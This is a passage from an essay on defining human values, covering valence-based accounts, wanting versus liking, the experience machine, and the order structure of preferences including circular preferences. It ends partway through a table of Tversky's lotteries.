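A standard difficulty for the hedonic account is that pleasures seem too varied to share a quality. Moen (2013), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, calls this the heterogeneity objection. Enjoying a hot bath feels very different from enjoying a crossword, and it is hard to find a feeling they share. Carruthers's evidence for a shared mechanism doesn't show that pleasures share a quality, because one mechanism could produce many different feelings. Carruthers also holds that valence can be unconscious. For example, a proofreader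 reads the word "island", which stirs memories of a Caribbean holiday, and the positive valence of those memories draws her attention to them before she is aware of them. If that is right, valence can't be a quality of conscious experience.

Worley proposes a third, constructive account in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. It treats the brain as a collection of mechanisms that each keep something within limits, much as a thermostat does, and that use valence as feedback. Values are what people experience when their brains combine these valence signals. Luis's wish to quit smoking might therefore come from many signals, none of which is about quitting.

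Worley thinks that Carruthers, in arguing against the hedonic account, overlooks how simple parts can interact to produce complicated results. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, although none of them reverses direction. But Worley does not work through Carruthers's cases, and describes the argument for the constructive account as a sketch. The argument relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors, and Worley presents it as a bet on what neuroscientists will find.

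Another problem with identifying values with an experience is that Rosa values honesty even while she is asleep, when she is presumably not experiencing any computation about it. The constructive account would be more plausible if it identified her values with how her brain is disposed to combine valence signals, whether or not it is combining them at the time. Worley's formal model can be read this way.

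### Worley's charge against Carruthers

Worley accuses Carruthers of a "wrong-way reduction", which means explaining a simple thing in terms of a more complex one. Valence is a fairly simple signal and values are complicated, so Worley thinks valence is more likely to explain value than the reverse.

The charge of circularity would be serious if Carruthers meant held values. Rosa would then value honesty because thinking about it feels good, and thinking about it would feel good because the feeling represents something she values. Worley, however, takes him to mean real values, whatever those are, and complains that the explanation then rests on something more obscure than valence.

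*On Valence* largely answers the charge, because adaptive value is neither a held value nor an unexplained kind of goodness. Adaptive value is complex, since it depends on a long evolutionary history, but explaining what a signal represents often involves something more complex than the signal. For example, explaining what a smoke alarm is for requires mentioning fires, which are much more complex than the alarm.

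Carruthers is also asking what valence is, while Worley is asking what held values are, so one could consistently hold both that valence represents adaptive value and that the brain constructs held values from valence. A definition of held values does not need to settle what valence represents, as long as valence can be identified in some way. It could even leave open whether valence is instead a command to have more or less of an experience, as Barlassina argues in *Beyond good and bad*.

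### From valence to a ranking

Worley turned the constructive account into a mathematical model with four parts. The symbols below are reconstructed from Worley's description in words, so the original notation may differ.

1. A person *H* lives in a world that could be in various states. If *x* is one of them, *H*(*x*) is that state as the person perceives it.
2. The person's brain has several valence functions, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. Each takes a perceived state and returns a number, which is positive if that part of the brain responds favourably and negative if it responds unfavourably.
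3. An aggregation function *A* combines these numbers into one, so that *P*(*x*) = *A*(*v*₁(*H*(*x*)), *v*₂(*H*(*x*)), …). Worley calls *P* the preference function.
4. The person ranks state *x* at least as high as state *y* exactly when *P*(*x*) ≥ *P*(*y*).

Suppose Luis has only two valence functions, one that responds to his craving and one to the health of his lungs. He has just finished dinner and can smoke a cigarette, chew nicotine gum or have nothing. The calculation might look like this, using invented numbers.

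| Perceived state | Craving | Lungs | Sum | Sum with lungs counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking a cigarette | +6 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Chewing gum | +3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Having nothing | −4 | +3 | −1 | +2 |

If Luis's brain adds the two numbers, he ranks gum first, the cigarette second and having nothing last. If it gives his lungs double weight, he ranks having nothing first and the cigarette last. The valence signals are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how the brain combines them. Worley prefers valence to behaviour as a starting point because scientists could in principle observe it. But Worley does not specify the rule for combining the signals (the aggregation function), so scientists would have to discover that as well as the signals.

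The first part of the model matters because people can misperceive things. If someone secretly swaps Luis's cigarettes for herbal ones and he can't tell the difference, the model assigns the same number to the state with real cigarettes and the state with herbal ones. The model can therefore represent what a person values by mistake, which a descriptive definition must be able to do.

Worley mentions several limitations. Giving every state a single number requires a complete ranking of states, which no human brain could work out. The model also describes a person at one instant, although the world changes while the brain is still computing, so it does not show how a value lasts. It also does not show what a person's best or ideal values would be, but a definition of the values someone holds does not need to.

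A more serious gap is that the model ranks whole states of the world, whereas people value things like honesty. One could say that Rosa values honesty if the model generally assigns a higher number to a state in which she tells the truth than to an otherwise similar state in which she lies. But her craving for crisps would also count as a value by this test, so for anyone who wants to separate values from cravings, the model at best describes what values are made from.

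### Thoughts and concepts instead of world states

Byrnes also describes valence as a function that returns a single number, but his function evaluates thoughts. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, he calls valence a signal that controls what happens to the current thought. If the signal is positive, the thought tends to stay and may lead to action, and if it is negative, the brain tends to discard the thought and look for another.

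As a result, one action can have several valences. Byrnes might find going to the gym appealing when he thinks of it as keeping his New Year's resolution, and unappealing when he thinks of it as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly. Luis may find a cigarette attractive when he thinks of it as the end of a good meal, and repellent when he thinks about his lungs. Worley's model would have to treat these as different perceived states, or as different valence functions responding to one state. Byrnes can explain more simply why Luis changes his mind when only his attention has shifted.

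In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of a teddy bear on the bed takes some of its valence from that particular bear, some from teddy bears in general and some from fuzzy things. Marco seems to be a counterexample, because the more he dislikes his neighbours, the more he enjoys the thought of defeating them. Byrnes answers such cases by treating "neighbours to be defeated" as a separate concept with its own positive valence. He may be right, but if every exception counts as a new concept, it is hard to see what could disprove the averaging rule.

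Byrnes says that valence is to values and desires as atoms are to bacteria. Bacteria consist entirely of atoms, but someone who understood only atoms would still have a lot to learn about bacteria. People can have thoughts about their own desires, and those thoughts have valences too. Luis can find the thought of smoking attractive and the thought of being someone who wants to smoke unattractive. A valence theorist can therefore describe Luis's conflict, but using the thought about his desire to decide what he values would bring back the difficulties with Lewis's definition.

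In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) attaches valence to concepts. He wanted a definition that designers could use to build machines that learn what people value. He thought the standard notion of preference was inadequate because it ignores what happens inside a person between a situation and a choice. In a test he uses as an example, children receive the treats from whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive the two on the other tray, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from the result would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

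Sotala starts from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to obtain rewards. A reward is something the agent receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. A "value function" assigns each situation a number representing its value. Walking to a restaurant may be no fun, but it has a high value for a hungry person who expects a good meal.

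Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and then come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records this value, at least partly, by attaching positive or negative feelings to the concepts. Held values are the concepts with these feelings attached. For example, if Rosa's parents praised her for telling the truth, the concept of honesty may have come to feel good in itself, so that it now matters to her even when nobody is there to praise her.

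If feelings record a value function, they should change with circumstances and spread to whatever predicts a good or bad outcome. Sotala gives evidence of both. Rats normally dislike very salty water but come to like it when their bodies lack salt. People attacked on a street may become afraid of walking there, and a fear of snakes can grow into a fear of zoos and then of any conversation that might lead to an invitation to one.

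Sotala's definition fits ordinary talk of values better than Worley's, because it lets someone value a concept such as honesty. It also allows for Ana, whose concept of honesty may carry no feeling. But Rosa's concept of crisps carries a pleasant feeling, so the definition still does not exclude her craving.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he compares liking to finding food palatable, and compares wanting to appetite or craving. Different brain processes underlie the two, and scientists can suppress one without affecting the other. An animal may pursue something it does not enjoy, or enjoy a sugar solution but do nothing to get it. A smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day and hardly enjoy it.

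Defining values in terms of valence is a problem because it is unclear whether valence is wanting or liking. For Byrnes it is closer to wanting. If he is cold, the thought of going upstairs for a sweater has positive valence even though climbing the stairs is not pleasant. He considers it almost a tautology that people do things when the thought of doing them has positive valence. But then the thought of a tenth cigarette also has positive valence for the smoker who lights it. Valence in this sense is so close to desire in the broad sense that positive valence is not enough for valuing.

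Sotala focuses on liking, arguing that wanting something without liking it may be closer to a compulsion than to a value. He admits that this is a conjecture. Focusing on liking gives the right result for a smoker who gets no pleasure from cigarettes, but not for a smoker who enjoys every cigarette and still wants to quit.

Carruthers replies that some urges to act do not come from valence. The brain's assessment of a situation can trigger an urge directly and separately produce a positive or negative feeling. A person who meets a bear may start to run before the unpleasantness of fear influences the decision. Wanting without liking would then be an urge without valence. This defends his own theory well, but it makes his disagreement with Byrnes clearer. Carruthers would say that an urge can move someone without any positive valence, whereas for Byrnes whatever finally moves someone to act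 has given the thought of acting positive valence. So the claim that values come from valence means different things in the two theories, and evidence for one version may not support the other.

### Whether the brain computes a single number

Economists commonly assume that people compare all their options on one scale. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, this assumption led neuroscientists to expect such a scale in the brain, and they were excited to find activity that tracked value. But Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that scientists have made very different proposals about what this scale, or "common currency", measures, including pleasure and pain and biological fitness.

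Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute any such quantity. A customer could choose between two cakes by comparing them first for chocolate and then for size, without giving either an overall score. *Under construction*, a 2020 review, points out that the single-scale model has been very successful at describing behaviour but leaves out how a brain would turn a cake with buttercream frosting into one number. Brain activity that tracks value could also reflect something else that valuable things have in common, such as their tendency to attract attention.

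Other evidence supports the idea of a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, questions whether there is one, but describes it as well established that certain brain regions respond to the size of a reward. The same regions track how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, and one part of them tracks the rate at which a person trades money for looking at attractive faces. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) report that the orbitofrontal cortex plays a part in the comparison itself. These findings are strong evidence that the brain compares very different rewards, but they fall well short of showing that it gives every option a single number.

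Carruthers's common scale requires only that the brain can compare valences, so it could exist without an overall number, but Worley's model needs one. If the brain never computes that number, *P* could still conveniently summarise what a person tends to choose, but scientists could not discover *P* by observing valence. The model would then lose its main advantage over theories that infer values from behaviour.

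### The level at which values exist

A reader of Worley's 2020 agenda accepted that the brain might use valence to rate most decisions, but denied that valence is what people mean by values. He thought that preferences and values are regular patterns in what people do, described at a higher level than the signals that produce each decision, and so can't be found among those signals.

Worley replied that both levels matter, and that an account of human values must also explain how neurons produce what people recognise as valuing. This is reasonable and fits Byrnes's comparison with atoms and bacteria. Similarly, a traffic jam consists only of vehicles, and someone who knows how vehicles brake can explain why jams form.

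But on this reply, valence alone is not enough for a definition. Just as a definition of a traffic jam has to say how the vehicles are arranged, a definition of held values has to say which patterns of valence count as valuing. Thoughts of honesty and of crisps can both have positive valence for Rosa. The difference may be that honesty still attracts her when she is tired, when a lie would be convenient and when she thinks about the kind of person she wants to be, while crisps lose their appeal once she has eaten.

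## Whether values are directed at experiences

Rosa craves crisps mostly for their taste, which is an experience, but the honesty she is attached to is a way of dealing with people rather than a feeling. The candidate definition covers both by requiring the object of a held value to be "an experience or a behaviour". People sometimes describe all values as directed at experiences, which can mean two things.

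On the strong reading, people value only experiences, so Rosa would value something like the ease she feels after telling the truth rather than honesty itself. On the weak reading, she can value anything, including honesty, but she can rank it against other things only by experiencing or imagining it.

The weak reading does not imply the strong one. People can't see a mountain without having a visual experience, but they see the mountain, not the experience. Carruthers argues that, similarly, people who imagine their options assess the things they imagine. If Rosa pictures herself handing back the extra change, she is assessing an honest act rather than her mental picture of it.

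### Worley's nested triples

Worley developed a version of the weak reading in several essays in 2018. The essays draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. They start from the phenomenological idea that every experience connects a subject to an object, so Worley writes each experience as a triple, {subject, experience, object}. For example, "I eat a sandwich" becomes {I, eat, sandwich}.

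The object of one triple can be another triple. If you watch me eat, the triple is {you, watch, {I, eat, sandwich}}. If you read my account of the meal, it is {you, read, {I, write, {I, eat, sandwich}}}. Worley calls the nested item an axia. A single thought can contain more than one axia, as when I believe that being hungry caused me to eat the sandwich.

"Experience" has an unusually broad meaning here. Eating and causing both count as the middle term of the triple. Worley describes physical things as clusters of stuff that experience other stuff, so the middle term is closer to "relation" than to "feeling". Someone can therefore accept that all values involve experience in this sense without thinking that people value only their feelings.

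Worley wanted axias to solve the problem of ranking different types of thing against each other. Decision theorists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. In textbook problems the options are a short list, but in life people have preferences about actions, outcomes and beliefs. Informing on a friend is something a person does, a prison sentence is something that happens to her, and trusting a friend is a state of mind. One type can be converted into another, for example by replacing an outcome with the action of bringing it about. Worley looked for a common type that would make such conversions unnecessary.

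Worley's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. Suppose the police question Ana and her supplier, Enzo, separately about the fake antiques. Ana can think about all of the following.

| Type | What Ana thinks about | As an axia |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Informing on Enzo | {Ana, informs on, Enzo} |
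| Outcome | Each informing on the other | {Ana, informs on, Enzo} and {Enzo, informs on, Ana} |
| Belief | Believing that Enzo has informed on her | {Ana, believes, {Enzo, informs on, Ana}} |

As objects of Ana's thought, these all belong to one type, so she can compare them. The notation also distinguishes minding Enzo's betrayal from minding only knowing about it. On the strong reading, Ana could mind only the knowing or some other experience of hers.

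Worley's notation for imagined outcomes blurs this distinction. When prisoner X considers an outcome in advance, Worley writes {X, imagine, {X, experience, outcome}}, so X imagines experiencing the outcome. Taken literally, this is close to the strong reading, while the weak reading needs only {X, imagine, outcome}. The extra layer makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both prisoners will find out what happened, but elsewhere it would exclude outcomes that a person never experiences.

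### Pancakes and rocks

Worley also holds that every thought anyone actually has is an axia, and that all axias are values. This includes thoughts that seem unrelated to value, such as "this is a pancake". According to Worley, merely having such a thought gives it a purpose, because the thinker attended to it and not to something else. Worley therefore describes axias as "values or priors", where a prior is a belief held before new evidence arrives.

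This threatens the distinction between valuing and believing. Ana's thought that honesty is good would be one of her values simply because she had it, and so would her thought that the shop shuts at six. Attention is also a poor sign of valuing, since people often dwell on an insult they would rather forget.

Worley partly avoids the problem by adding that people are indifferent between most pairs of axias. In that case, being an axia only makes something eligible for ranking, and it would be clearer to call axias possible objects of value. The triple's middle term already distinguishes valuing from believing, as in {Rosa, wants, rain} and {Rosa, expects, rain}, which have the same object.

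Worley also holds that everything is conscious to some degree. A thing that experiences itself, {T, experience, T}, contains feedback, as a steam engine does when its governor adjusts the throttle. A thing that experiences itself experiencing itself, {T, experience, {T, experience, T}}, is conscious in Worley's sense. Since the parts of any object act on one another, Worley concludes that even rocks are very slightly conscious.

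The argument depends on using "experience" to mean physical interaction. The parts of a rock press on each other, but it does not follow that the rock feels anything. Worley regards the conclusion as nearly vacuous, because scientists must still find out which things are conscious enough for it to matter. Combined with the claim that all axias are values, though, it seems to give rocks faint values. A definition of held values needs neither claim, since it only has to cover agents that compare the things they think about. In *Phenomenological AI Alignment*, which now collects these essays, Worley says he no longer necessarily endorses everything in them but still endorses their spirit.

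### Valence as a command

The strong reading gets some support from imperativism, the theory that pleasant and unpleasant experiences contain commands. Imperativism competes with Carruthers's view that valence represents things as good or bad. Barlassina and Hayward (2019) propose in *More of me! Less of me!* that the command is about the experience itself. The pleasure of eating a biscuit includes the command "More of me!", and the pain of a burn includes "Less of me!". *Loopy regulations* (Barlassina and Hayward, 2019) describes the resulting loop, in which the pleasure of morning coffee makes a person drink more, which produces more pleasure.

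Two cases in Barlassina's *Valence* favour this version. Someone who twists an ankle wants it to heal but also wants the pain to stop, and a command about the ankle alone would not explain the second wish. Someone who has eaten a hot pepper gulps milk just to get rid of the sensation, although he knows that the pepper has done no damage.

Carruthers can accept both cases, because he thinks people assess their own experiences as well as the outside world. He uses this to explain another of Barlassina's examples, in which a crowd applauds a general and a saint, and both feel proud. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified at feeling proud, because the saint believes a servant of God should be humble. The saint's dismay is directed at an experience. Such cases show that people care about some of their experiences, which the weak reading also allows.

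Carruthers raises three objections to imperativism itself. First, he argues that the command is unnecessary, because if valence represents how good or bad things are, that already explains how people use it to learn and choose. Second, he argues that a command to get more or less of something should involve brain areas that prepare movements or keep track of goals, but valence mainly involves other areas, such as the orbitofrontal cortex. Third, he points out that unpleasant experiences can hold a person's attention. People who pass a gruesome accident often can't help looking, even though the command "Less of me!" should make them look away.

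In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina answer the first objection with a test. A mental state is more like a command than a report if it reveals more about what the person will do than about how the world is. Cool air is pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled, so its pleasantness reveals little about the temperature but helps predict whether the person will stay in the draught.

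They expect an opponent to reply that the pleasantness represents a combination of air temperature and body temperature as good. They object that this property would be artificial, because it would consist of either cool air with a hot body or warm air with a cold one. But the two combinations share an obvious feature: each brings the body back towards its normal temperature. So the test does not clearly favour commands.

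Their answer about the brain is better. A command to have less of something specifies no movement, so it need not involve the areas that control movement. The command is also different from an intention, since a marathon runner's pain may command her to stop while she still intends to finish. Martínez and Barlassina do not discuss the accident. An imperativist could say that curiosity overrides the command, as determination does in the runner, but people often say that they kept looking *because* it was so horrible.

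Even if valence is a command, the strong reading does not follow. Martínez and Barlassina leave open whether the command is about an experience or something in the world. Martínez prefers the second view, in which a backache commands a person to reduce the damage to his back.

The strong reading also needs the claim that all values come from valence. Carruthers warns that if valence underlies every decision and is always about an experience, then people do everything to secure experiences for themselves. He thinks that valence underlies decisions but is mostly about the world. Barlassina thinks that valence is about experience but that most motives to act on the world do not come from it. He gives the examples of typing, when his brain issues commands to his fingers that have nothing to do with how he feels, and hunger, which can make people look for food without being pleasant or unpleasant.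 Each of them accepts half of the argument for the strong reading, but neither accepts its conclusion.

### The experience machine

In a passage quoted on a University of Notre Dame course page, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

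Philosophers usually use this example against theories of well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* identifies the target as mental statism, the view that only a person's mental states affect how well her life goes. The strong reading is instead a claim about what people value. It is easier to refute because it covers every value anyone holds, so a single person who refuses to plug in for the sake of something other than an experience is a counterexample.

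De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, doubts that people refuse to plug in because they value reality. They may just prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency called status quo bias. He therefore reversed the example, asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and to say whether they would like to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

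According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were prisoners in real life and 50% of those told they were artists. Each group had 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly everyone should have unplugged. But the results also do not support the strong reading, that people value only experiences. Thirteen students chose a real life they knew nothing about, with no promise that it would feel better. Some of them may have been curious, and perhaps curiosity is a desire for the experience of finding out, but that is unlikely to explain every case.

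The students who turned down Monaco are harder to interpret. They rejected what sounds like a more enjoyable life, so they were probably not just seeking enjoyment. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, suggests that they may have wanted to keep their existing relationships. But their friends were part of the program, so a defender of the strong reading can say that these students valued the familiar experience of having those friends.

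Weijers had already tried to make Nozick's example less biased by removing irrelevant worries, asking people to choose on behalf of a stranger, and trying to neutralise the attraction of the status quo. Together, these changes made a difference of 40 percentage points. Weijers (2014) concluded in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that the improved version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that base well-being on mental states. Choosing for a stranger may be a fairer test of those theories, but it is a poor way to find out what the chooser values, because people can value things they wouldn't recommend to a stranger. Marco, for example, values his feud but probably wouldn't recommend it to one.

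In a later survey, Weijers described a machine that would give people vastly more enjoyable experiences for the rest of their lives and make them forget they were in it. Of 140 Americans, 58% said they should refuse. In a version given to another 101 people, their families and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and only 32% said they should refuse. The strong reading can explain that drop, since life outside would be lonelier. It is harder to reconcile with the 58% who said they should refuse experiences described as more enjoyable.

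These surveys may also understate how many people value something besides their own experiences. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on their families and friends and say which choice would be best for themselves. A mother could say that the machine would be best for her and still refuse it for her children's sake.

De Brigard (2025) maintains his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, pointing out that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But people in Second Life can meet one another, which they couldn't do in Nozick's experience machine.

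A defender of the strong reading could say that people refuse because the thought of the tank is unpleasant and they want to avoid that feeling. If so, they should be willing to take a pill that makes the thought pleasant and then plug in. Someone who also refuses the pill is not just trying to avoid a feeling. The thought upsets her because she already cares about something the machine would take away, such as actually bringing up her children.

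### Wishes about what happens after death

Wishes about what happens after one's death are also a problem for the strong reading, because the person will presumably never experience their fulfilment. Suppose Marco owns a strip of land between his house and his neighbours' and is determined that they will never have it, so he pays a lawyer to write a will leaving it to a distant cousin. On the strong reading, he must value an experience, such as the satisfaction he feels on leaving the lawyer's office.

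A dishonest lawyer could charge Marco half as much, do nothing, and leave him just as satisfied, provided that Marco never found out. If Marco wanted only satisfaction, this lawyer would be the better deal. Yet Marco would want to avoid the dishonest lawyer, and the natural explanation is that he cares who gets the land.

Letting the strong reading include other people's experiences would help a little, since Marco may relish the thought of the neighbours' annoyance. But some wishes do not seem to be about anyone's experience. Rosa might leave money to keep a cave of prehistoric paintings sealed, so that they survive although nobody will ever see them again. She can imagine the paintings intact and prefer this to their crumbling away. That is enough for the weak reading, unless it requires her to imagine *experiencing* the outcome, as Worley's notation does.

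### Experiences as lived and as remembered

When people value an experience, they may care about it as they live through it or as they remember it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman and colleagues (1993) gave participants two painful trials. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature gradually rose to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When they later had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one.

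The long trial contains all the pain of the short one, plus half a minute of milder pain. Participants who wanted to suffer as little as possible should therefore have chosen the short trial. They seem to have relied on their memories, in which the milder ending counted for more than the extra time.

People who chose the long trial may have cared about the pain as they would live through it, and misjudged it because their memories were misleading. Or they may have cared about having an episode that ended well, or one that they would remember as less bad. Researchers could test this by explaining, just before people chose, that the long trial was the short trial with 30 seconds of pain added. Anyone who then switched to the short trial had probably been trying to avoid pain.

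Worley's notation helps describe the first possibility. In {participant, remember, {participant, feel, cold}}, the pain is the object, and the participant ranks it by remembering it. If people rank things only through their thoughts about them, as the weak reading holds, an inaccurate thought can lead them to rank something in a way that does not fit what they care about. This can happen with experiences as well as with land or paintings.

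### Feelings and what triggers them

Wentworth uses yearning to discover values, which might suggest that values are about feelings. His essay even describes values, roughly, as the yearning people feel when they imagine something. A commenter asked whether he meant the feelings or the real-world things that trigger them. The commenter added that if he meant the feelings, people might one day be able to produce them artificially at almost no cost.

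In the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth answered that, loosely speaking, values are the things that trigger the feelings, and "definitely not the feelings themselves". On this view, yearning indicates what someone values, much as a thermometer indicates temperature. Someone who yearns for a night of dancing values the dancing, and artificially inducing the yearning would not give them the dancing.

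But what triggers a feeling may not be what the feeling is about. Another commenter mentioned Pavlov's dog, which probably feels good when it hears the bell because it expects food. The bell triggers the feeling, but a dog that got only the bell would still be hungry. Similarly, the smell of floor polish might make Luis long for his grandmother's house, though he has no interest in floor polish. Wentworth's answer works if "the thing that triggers the feeling" means the thing the feeling is about.

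The second condition of the candidate definition is therefore too narrow. It requires *x* to be an experience or a behaviour, but someone can value the survival of paintings in a sealed cave, which is neither. It should require only that *x* is something the agent can experience or imagine. This still excludes things a person has no way of thinking about, so a medieval monk could not have valued the privacy of email. But it excludes little else, so the definition now depends almost entirely on which mental state counts as valuing and on what it takes for such states to have an order.

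## What it means for values to be orderable

The candidate definition requires only that a value someone holds can take a place in an order. Whether people meet that requirement depends on what counts as an order. Suppose Rosa values honesty, kindness and punctuality. An order could mean only that she cares about one of these more than another, or that she can place everything she values on a single scale.

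### Ties, gaps and circles

One relation can describe any ranking. Let *x* ≼ *y* mean that *y* ranks at least as high as *x*. If honesty ranks at least as high as kindness for Rosa, but not vice versa, honesty ranks strictly higher, written kindness ≺ honesty. If each ranks at least as high as the other, they tie. If neither does, her ranking has a gap.

- A ranking is *reflexive* if every item ranks at least as high as itself, so that honesty ≼ honesty.
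- It is *transitive* if *x* ≼ *y* and *y* ≼ *z* always imply *x* ≼ *z*. If punctuality ≼ kindness and kindness ≼ honesty, then punctuality ≼ honesty.
- It is *complete* if, for any *x* and *y*, either *x* ≼ *y* or *y* ≼ *x*, so that there are no gaps.

A weak order is complete and transitive, so it can have ties but no gaps. It is also reflexive, because completeness applies even when *x* and *y* are the same item. A partial order is reflexive and transitive, and can have gaps but no ties between different items. Rosa's ranking could take any of these forms.

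| Rosa's ranking | Transitive | Complete | Kind of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above kindness, and both above punctuality | Yes | Yes | Weak and partial |
| Honesty above the other two, which tie | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Honesty above the other two, with a gap between them | Yes | No | Partial |
| Honesty above kindness, kindness above punctuality, punctuality above honesty | No | Yes | Neither |

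Rosa might shrug at a choice between kindness and punctuality either because they tie in her ranking or because her ranking has a gap and doesn't order them. If they tie and her ranking is transitive, anything she ranks above kindness must also rank above punctuality. This doesn't follow if there is a gap.

### Putting numbers on values

Suppose honesty gets the number 3, kindness 2 and punctuality 1. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 2 and 1 would do just as well. On a cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the differences matter too. With 3, 2 and 1, the gap between honesty and kindness equals the gap between kindness and punctuality, but with 100, 2 and 1 the first gap is 98 times the second. Temperature scales are cardinal, so converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not which of two rises is bigger.

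"Rosa cares more about honesty than kindness" is an ordinal claim, and "she cares *much* more about honesty" is at least partly cardinal. Ordinal numbers aren't enough for the model in which Luis's brain adds signals about his craving and his lungs, because doubling the numbers for his lungs changed the result without changing their order.

Giving each value a single number, on either kind of scale, makes the ranking complete, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. It also makes the ranking transitive. If the number for honesty is larger than the number for kindness, which is larger than the number for punctuality, then honesty's number is larger than punctuality's, so punctuality cannot also rank above honesty. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), therefore warn that giving up transitivity would endanger the whole idea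 of a utility function.

Conversely, numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list. We can assign each item the number of items that rank no higher than it does. With infinitely many options, this may be impossible. For example, someone might always prefer the more honest of two acts, however small the difference, and consider kindness only when the acts are equally honest. If honesty and kindness vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, but we cannot represent it by assigning each act a single real number.

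Numbers can represent circular preferences if they are assigned to pairs of items instead of single items. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a function *v*(*x*, *y*) that is positive if a person prefers *x* to *y*, negative if she prefers *y* to *x*, and zero if she is indifferent. If each option has a utility *u*, then *v*(*x*, *y*) is *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). But *v* could also be 1 for honesty over kindness, 1 for kindness over punctuality and 1 for punctuality over honesty, which no utilities could produce. The method still cannot represent gaps in a person's preferences, because every pair gets a number.

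### Worley's approximate order

The valence model gives every state of the world one number, so it implies a complete and transitive ranking. Yet in early 2018 Worley had criticised the use of decision theory to define shared values, partly because real agents do not have such rankings. People's preferences have gaps and cycles, and machines have too little computing power to be perfectly consistent. Worley also thought, mistakenly, that utility functions rule out ties, when in fact two options can have the same number. The objection still holds because of the gaps and cycles.

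Worley concluded that people have only an "approximate order", which is a ranking that meets two conditions:

1. For every item *a*, *a* ≼ *a*.
2. There are items *a* and *b* such that *a* ≼ *b*.

A person can meet condition 2 without ranking one thing against another, because *a* and *b* can be the same. By condition 1, honesty ≼ honesty, so honesty can be both *a* and *b*. Any reflexive ranking of at least one item therefore meets condition 2.

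Reflexivity alone excludes almost nothing, since nobody denies that honesty ranks at least as high as itself. Three items form three pairs, and in each pair the first item may rank higher, the second may rank higher, they may tie, or there may be a gap. These four possibilities per pair give 64 reflexive rankings. All of them are approximate orders, including the one in which Rosa ranks nothing against anything else, but only 13 are weak orders.

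Condition 2 should be repaired to require items *a* and *b* such that *a* ≺ *b*. Requiring only that *a* and *b* be different would not be enough, because a person for whom everything tied would still qualify. The repaired condition excludes the eight rankings that consist entirely of ties and gaps. It still allows circular rankings and people who compare only some things, as Worley intended.

Even the repaired condition is too weak for a definition of held values, because it concerns the ranking as a whole. Rosa could satisfy it by preferring tea to coffee, even if honesty had no place in her ranking. The third condition of the candidate definition should therefore require that *x* itself rank strictly above or below something else. This is easy to satisfy, since even a fanatic who cared only about the survival of his sect could do so by ranking its survival above its destruction.

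In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley gives up the approximate order because of an idea from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong suggests that each option should include the history leading up to it, and that a person's preferences cover only the parts of the world she thinks about. If Luis prefers soup to salad in January and salad to soup in July, he is consistent, because soup in January and soup in July are different options. This explains away many apparently circular preferences, but the same reasoning could make circular preferences impossible. If tea chosen over coffee and tea rejected for cocoa were also different options, everyone's preferences would be transitive by definition.

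Worley was also unsure whether the valence model's completeness is "a feature or a bug". Theories of rational choice assume a complete ranking, but no human brain could work one out. Worley suggested the model could stay as it is, with another mechanism to represent the part of the ranking a brain actually computes.

The doubt is less serious if a ranking describes what someone is disposed to prefer. Rosa has probably never compared missing a train with burning a dinner, but she could do so immediately if asked, and nobody needs to have worked out her answer in advance. Whether people's dispositions are free of gaps and circles is an empirical question.

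### Evidence of circular preferences

The best-known evidence of circular preferences comes from experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. His main experiment used five lotteries, each with a single prize. These are the versions that Regenwetter and colleagues later used, with prizes in 2007 dollars.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $28.00 |
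| *b* | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $22.40 |

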